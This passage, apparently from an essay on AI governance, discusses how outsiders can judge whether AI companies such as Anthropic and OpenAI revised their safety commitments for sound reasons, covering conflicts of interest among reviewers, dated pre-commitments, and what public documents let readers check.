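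One way to ease this conflict is to write down in advance what evidence would justify a change. Karnofsky has a private document on when a unilateral pause would be right, and says he may make a version of it public. If Anthropic published a list like that, or left a dated copy with a third party, outsiders could later compare the company's decisions with it. Karnofsky's doubts about specifying such circumstances in advance matter less here, because a dated record doesn't need to be binding. It would only make it harder for the company to reinterpret its criteria later to favour release.

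The merits test leaves the decision with the people who have the most to gain. They also know the most, while outsiders may see too little of the evidence or have their own reasons to please the company. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company's work. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares might still hope for a grant from people who do. Government agencies avoid that problem, but he thinks they are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company.

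People distrust a change made eight days before a release because the company is under pressure to launch. The date would matter much less if a reviewer with no stake in the launch, even one not fully independent of the company, had examined the evidence and agreed that the old security standard was mistaken.

A sound correction can also fail the execution test, since a goal that a company can't reach is sometimes a bad goal. Anthropic allows for this with the word "simply", which permits a lower goal if there is another reason as well. But a company under pressure can nearly always find another reason. The revision would be more convincing if the new goal were still the highest the company could reach.

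A precise account of a security weakness may help a thief. This justifies withholding details such as which systems are exposed, but it is a poor reason to withhold a rough count of the employees that a standard no longer covers.

### What outsiders can check from public documents

Outsiders can check disclosure more fully than the other tests, if they have the old text. Anthropic promises to keep past versions of its Roadmap online, so readers will be able to see whether it has made a goal easier. They can also compare the dates of a revision and a release, but they can't check when executives first knew they had a problem.

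Published rules show who must approve a change, but not what the Long-Term Benefit Trust advised or whether a board member objected. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the results were good. Outsiders aren't even sure how OpenAI organises its safety work, since the company disputes the report, relayed by Constantin, that it broke up its Preparedness team.

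Readers can compare an old protection with its replacement on paper, but they need test results to know whether the new one works. They can only partly assess the merits. Published experiments helped a great deal with persuasion but hardly at all with insider security, where the relevant facts are inside the company. The execution test is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because a company that has fallen short has little reason to announce it, though setting dates for goals helps because outsiders can see when a deadline is missed.

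For these four changes, the companies could fill several of the gaps without revealing anything sensitive. Anthropic could say when its leaders first expected to drop the pause. OpenAI could say who approved the removal of persuasion and when it adopted its standard for a Critical model.
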